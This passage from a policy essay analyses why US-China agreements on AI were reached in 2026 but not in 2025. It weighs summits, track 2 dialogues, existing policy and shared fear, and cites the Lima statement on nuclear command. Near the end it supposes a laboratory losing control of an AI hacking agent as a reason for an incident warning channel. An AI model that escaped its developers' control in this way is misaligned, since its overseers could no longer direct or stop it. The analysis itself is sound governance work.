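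The two sides may also have disagreed sincerely about the danger. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Hass said that Chinese members of the dialogue had seemed more skeptical about when, or whether, AI would match human abilities in general. Lu said that current methods would not achieve this, while Xiao described a fierce debate on the question in China. A Chinese official who shared Lu's view could have believed that American worries about runaway AI were academic, rather than saying so as a bargaining tactic. The Lima sentence avoided this disagreement, because a person can oppose letting software launch nuclear weapons however capable it is.

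#### The dialogue of 2026 and the silence of 2025

In both years, Trump was president and the United States had the strongest models. The presidents met in Busan in October 2025 without restarting the talks, so a summit alone was not enough. Unofficial "track 2" talks were not enough either. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had planned a twelfth round for February 2025, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists a meeting in Shanghai that July.

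At least two things changed in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the presidents planned a series of meetings that gave officials repeated deadlines. Singer adds that China had begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had tested models for extreme risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark called its results similar to Anthropic's. These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Mythos could also support Bessent's explanation, because it may have made American officials more confident of their lead and Chinese officials more anxious.

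### Reasons for caution

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of conditions that tend to change together. For example, the failures in Paris and over the UN panel both came after Trump's return and both involved large multilateral bodies. The choice of cases also matters, since including Seoul in May 2024 would have added a failure on the Chinese side under a US administration that favored safety agreements.

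The negotiating records, which might show whether a phrase came from a track 2 memo or from a president, are closed. For now, most of the evidence comes from people explaining their own successes. Kahl and Hass credit a dialogue they helped lead, Zhang credits meetings he cofounded, and Bessent credits American strength.

A government's policy at the time is also difficult to establish. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that US officials were discussing guardrails with China in September 2026 while Trump publicly rejected them. Anyone relying on the president's words would have predicted no agreement. Experience in earlier talks did not guarantee a correct prediction either. Seth Center, who helped lead the American team in Geneva, expressed doubts about the September summit in an interview three days before the governments announced the channel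 (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, 2026, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*).

### The explanations that hold up

Existing policy best explains where the two governments agreed. Each agreement fitted what both were already doing or willing to do, and the proposals in Paris, in Geneva and in the panel vote did not. This explanation risks being circular if the only evidence of a government's policy is what it signs. There is better evidence for the Lima statement, because Washington had published its position years earlier. But a matching policy was not always enough. The United States supported human control but voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, because it also cared about who was making the demand.

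For agreements between the two governments alone, a presidential meeting seems to have been almost as important. The promises made at Woodside, Lima, Beijing and Washington each came from a meeting between the presidents. Busan shows that the presidents also needed a subject on which both saw a reason to act. In 2026, that subject was the new hacking abilities of AI models.

Every agreement was probably easier to reach because it was loosely worded and not legally binding, but some of the failed attempts had these features too. Nobody can tell whether they were essential, because neither government has offered the other a binding text on AI. Third countries and the UN were necessary for the large declarations but didn't matter for the bilateral ones. The American lead in AI explains the least, because it existed both when the two governments agreed and when they didn't.

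Track 2 talks cannot explain the timing of the agreement, because they continued whether relations were good or bad, but they may explain some of its content. When officials needed a sentence for the Lima summit, experts from both countries had already discussed the principle and found it acceptable. This modest contribution could matter a good deal in the short time before a summit.

Most of these conditions also kept the agreements shallow. A text that matches existing policy requires neither government to change what it does, and loose wording is hard to violate. A summit deadline encourages officials to announce an agreement before they have settled the details, such as the threshold missing from the incident channel. An agreement aimed at terrorists does not cover what the two governments might do to each other.

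Shared fear is a partial exception, because it can give each government a reason to want the other to act. If a Chinese laboratory loses control of a hacking agent, Washington benefits from an early warning, and Beijing benefits from one if an American laboratory does. Fred Teng, president of the America China Public Affairs Institute, told Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, that such cooperation "is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection". That argument could support a more demanding agreement than either government has accepted so far.

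Track 2 participants have already worked on some of the details. In one exercise, an AI weapon accidentally kills a pilot from another country, and the participants quickly recognized that neither government would believe the other's explanation. The group that met in Thailand was therefore developing guidelines for investigating the cause of such an accident and keeping the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed it, according to DefenseScoop. The governments could use similar rules to decide what should follow a warning through the incident channel. But each military would have to reveal enough about its weapon's failure for a rival to believe its explanation, and a summit deadline gives it little reason to do that.
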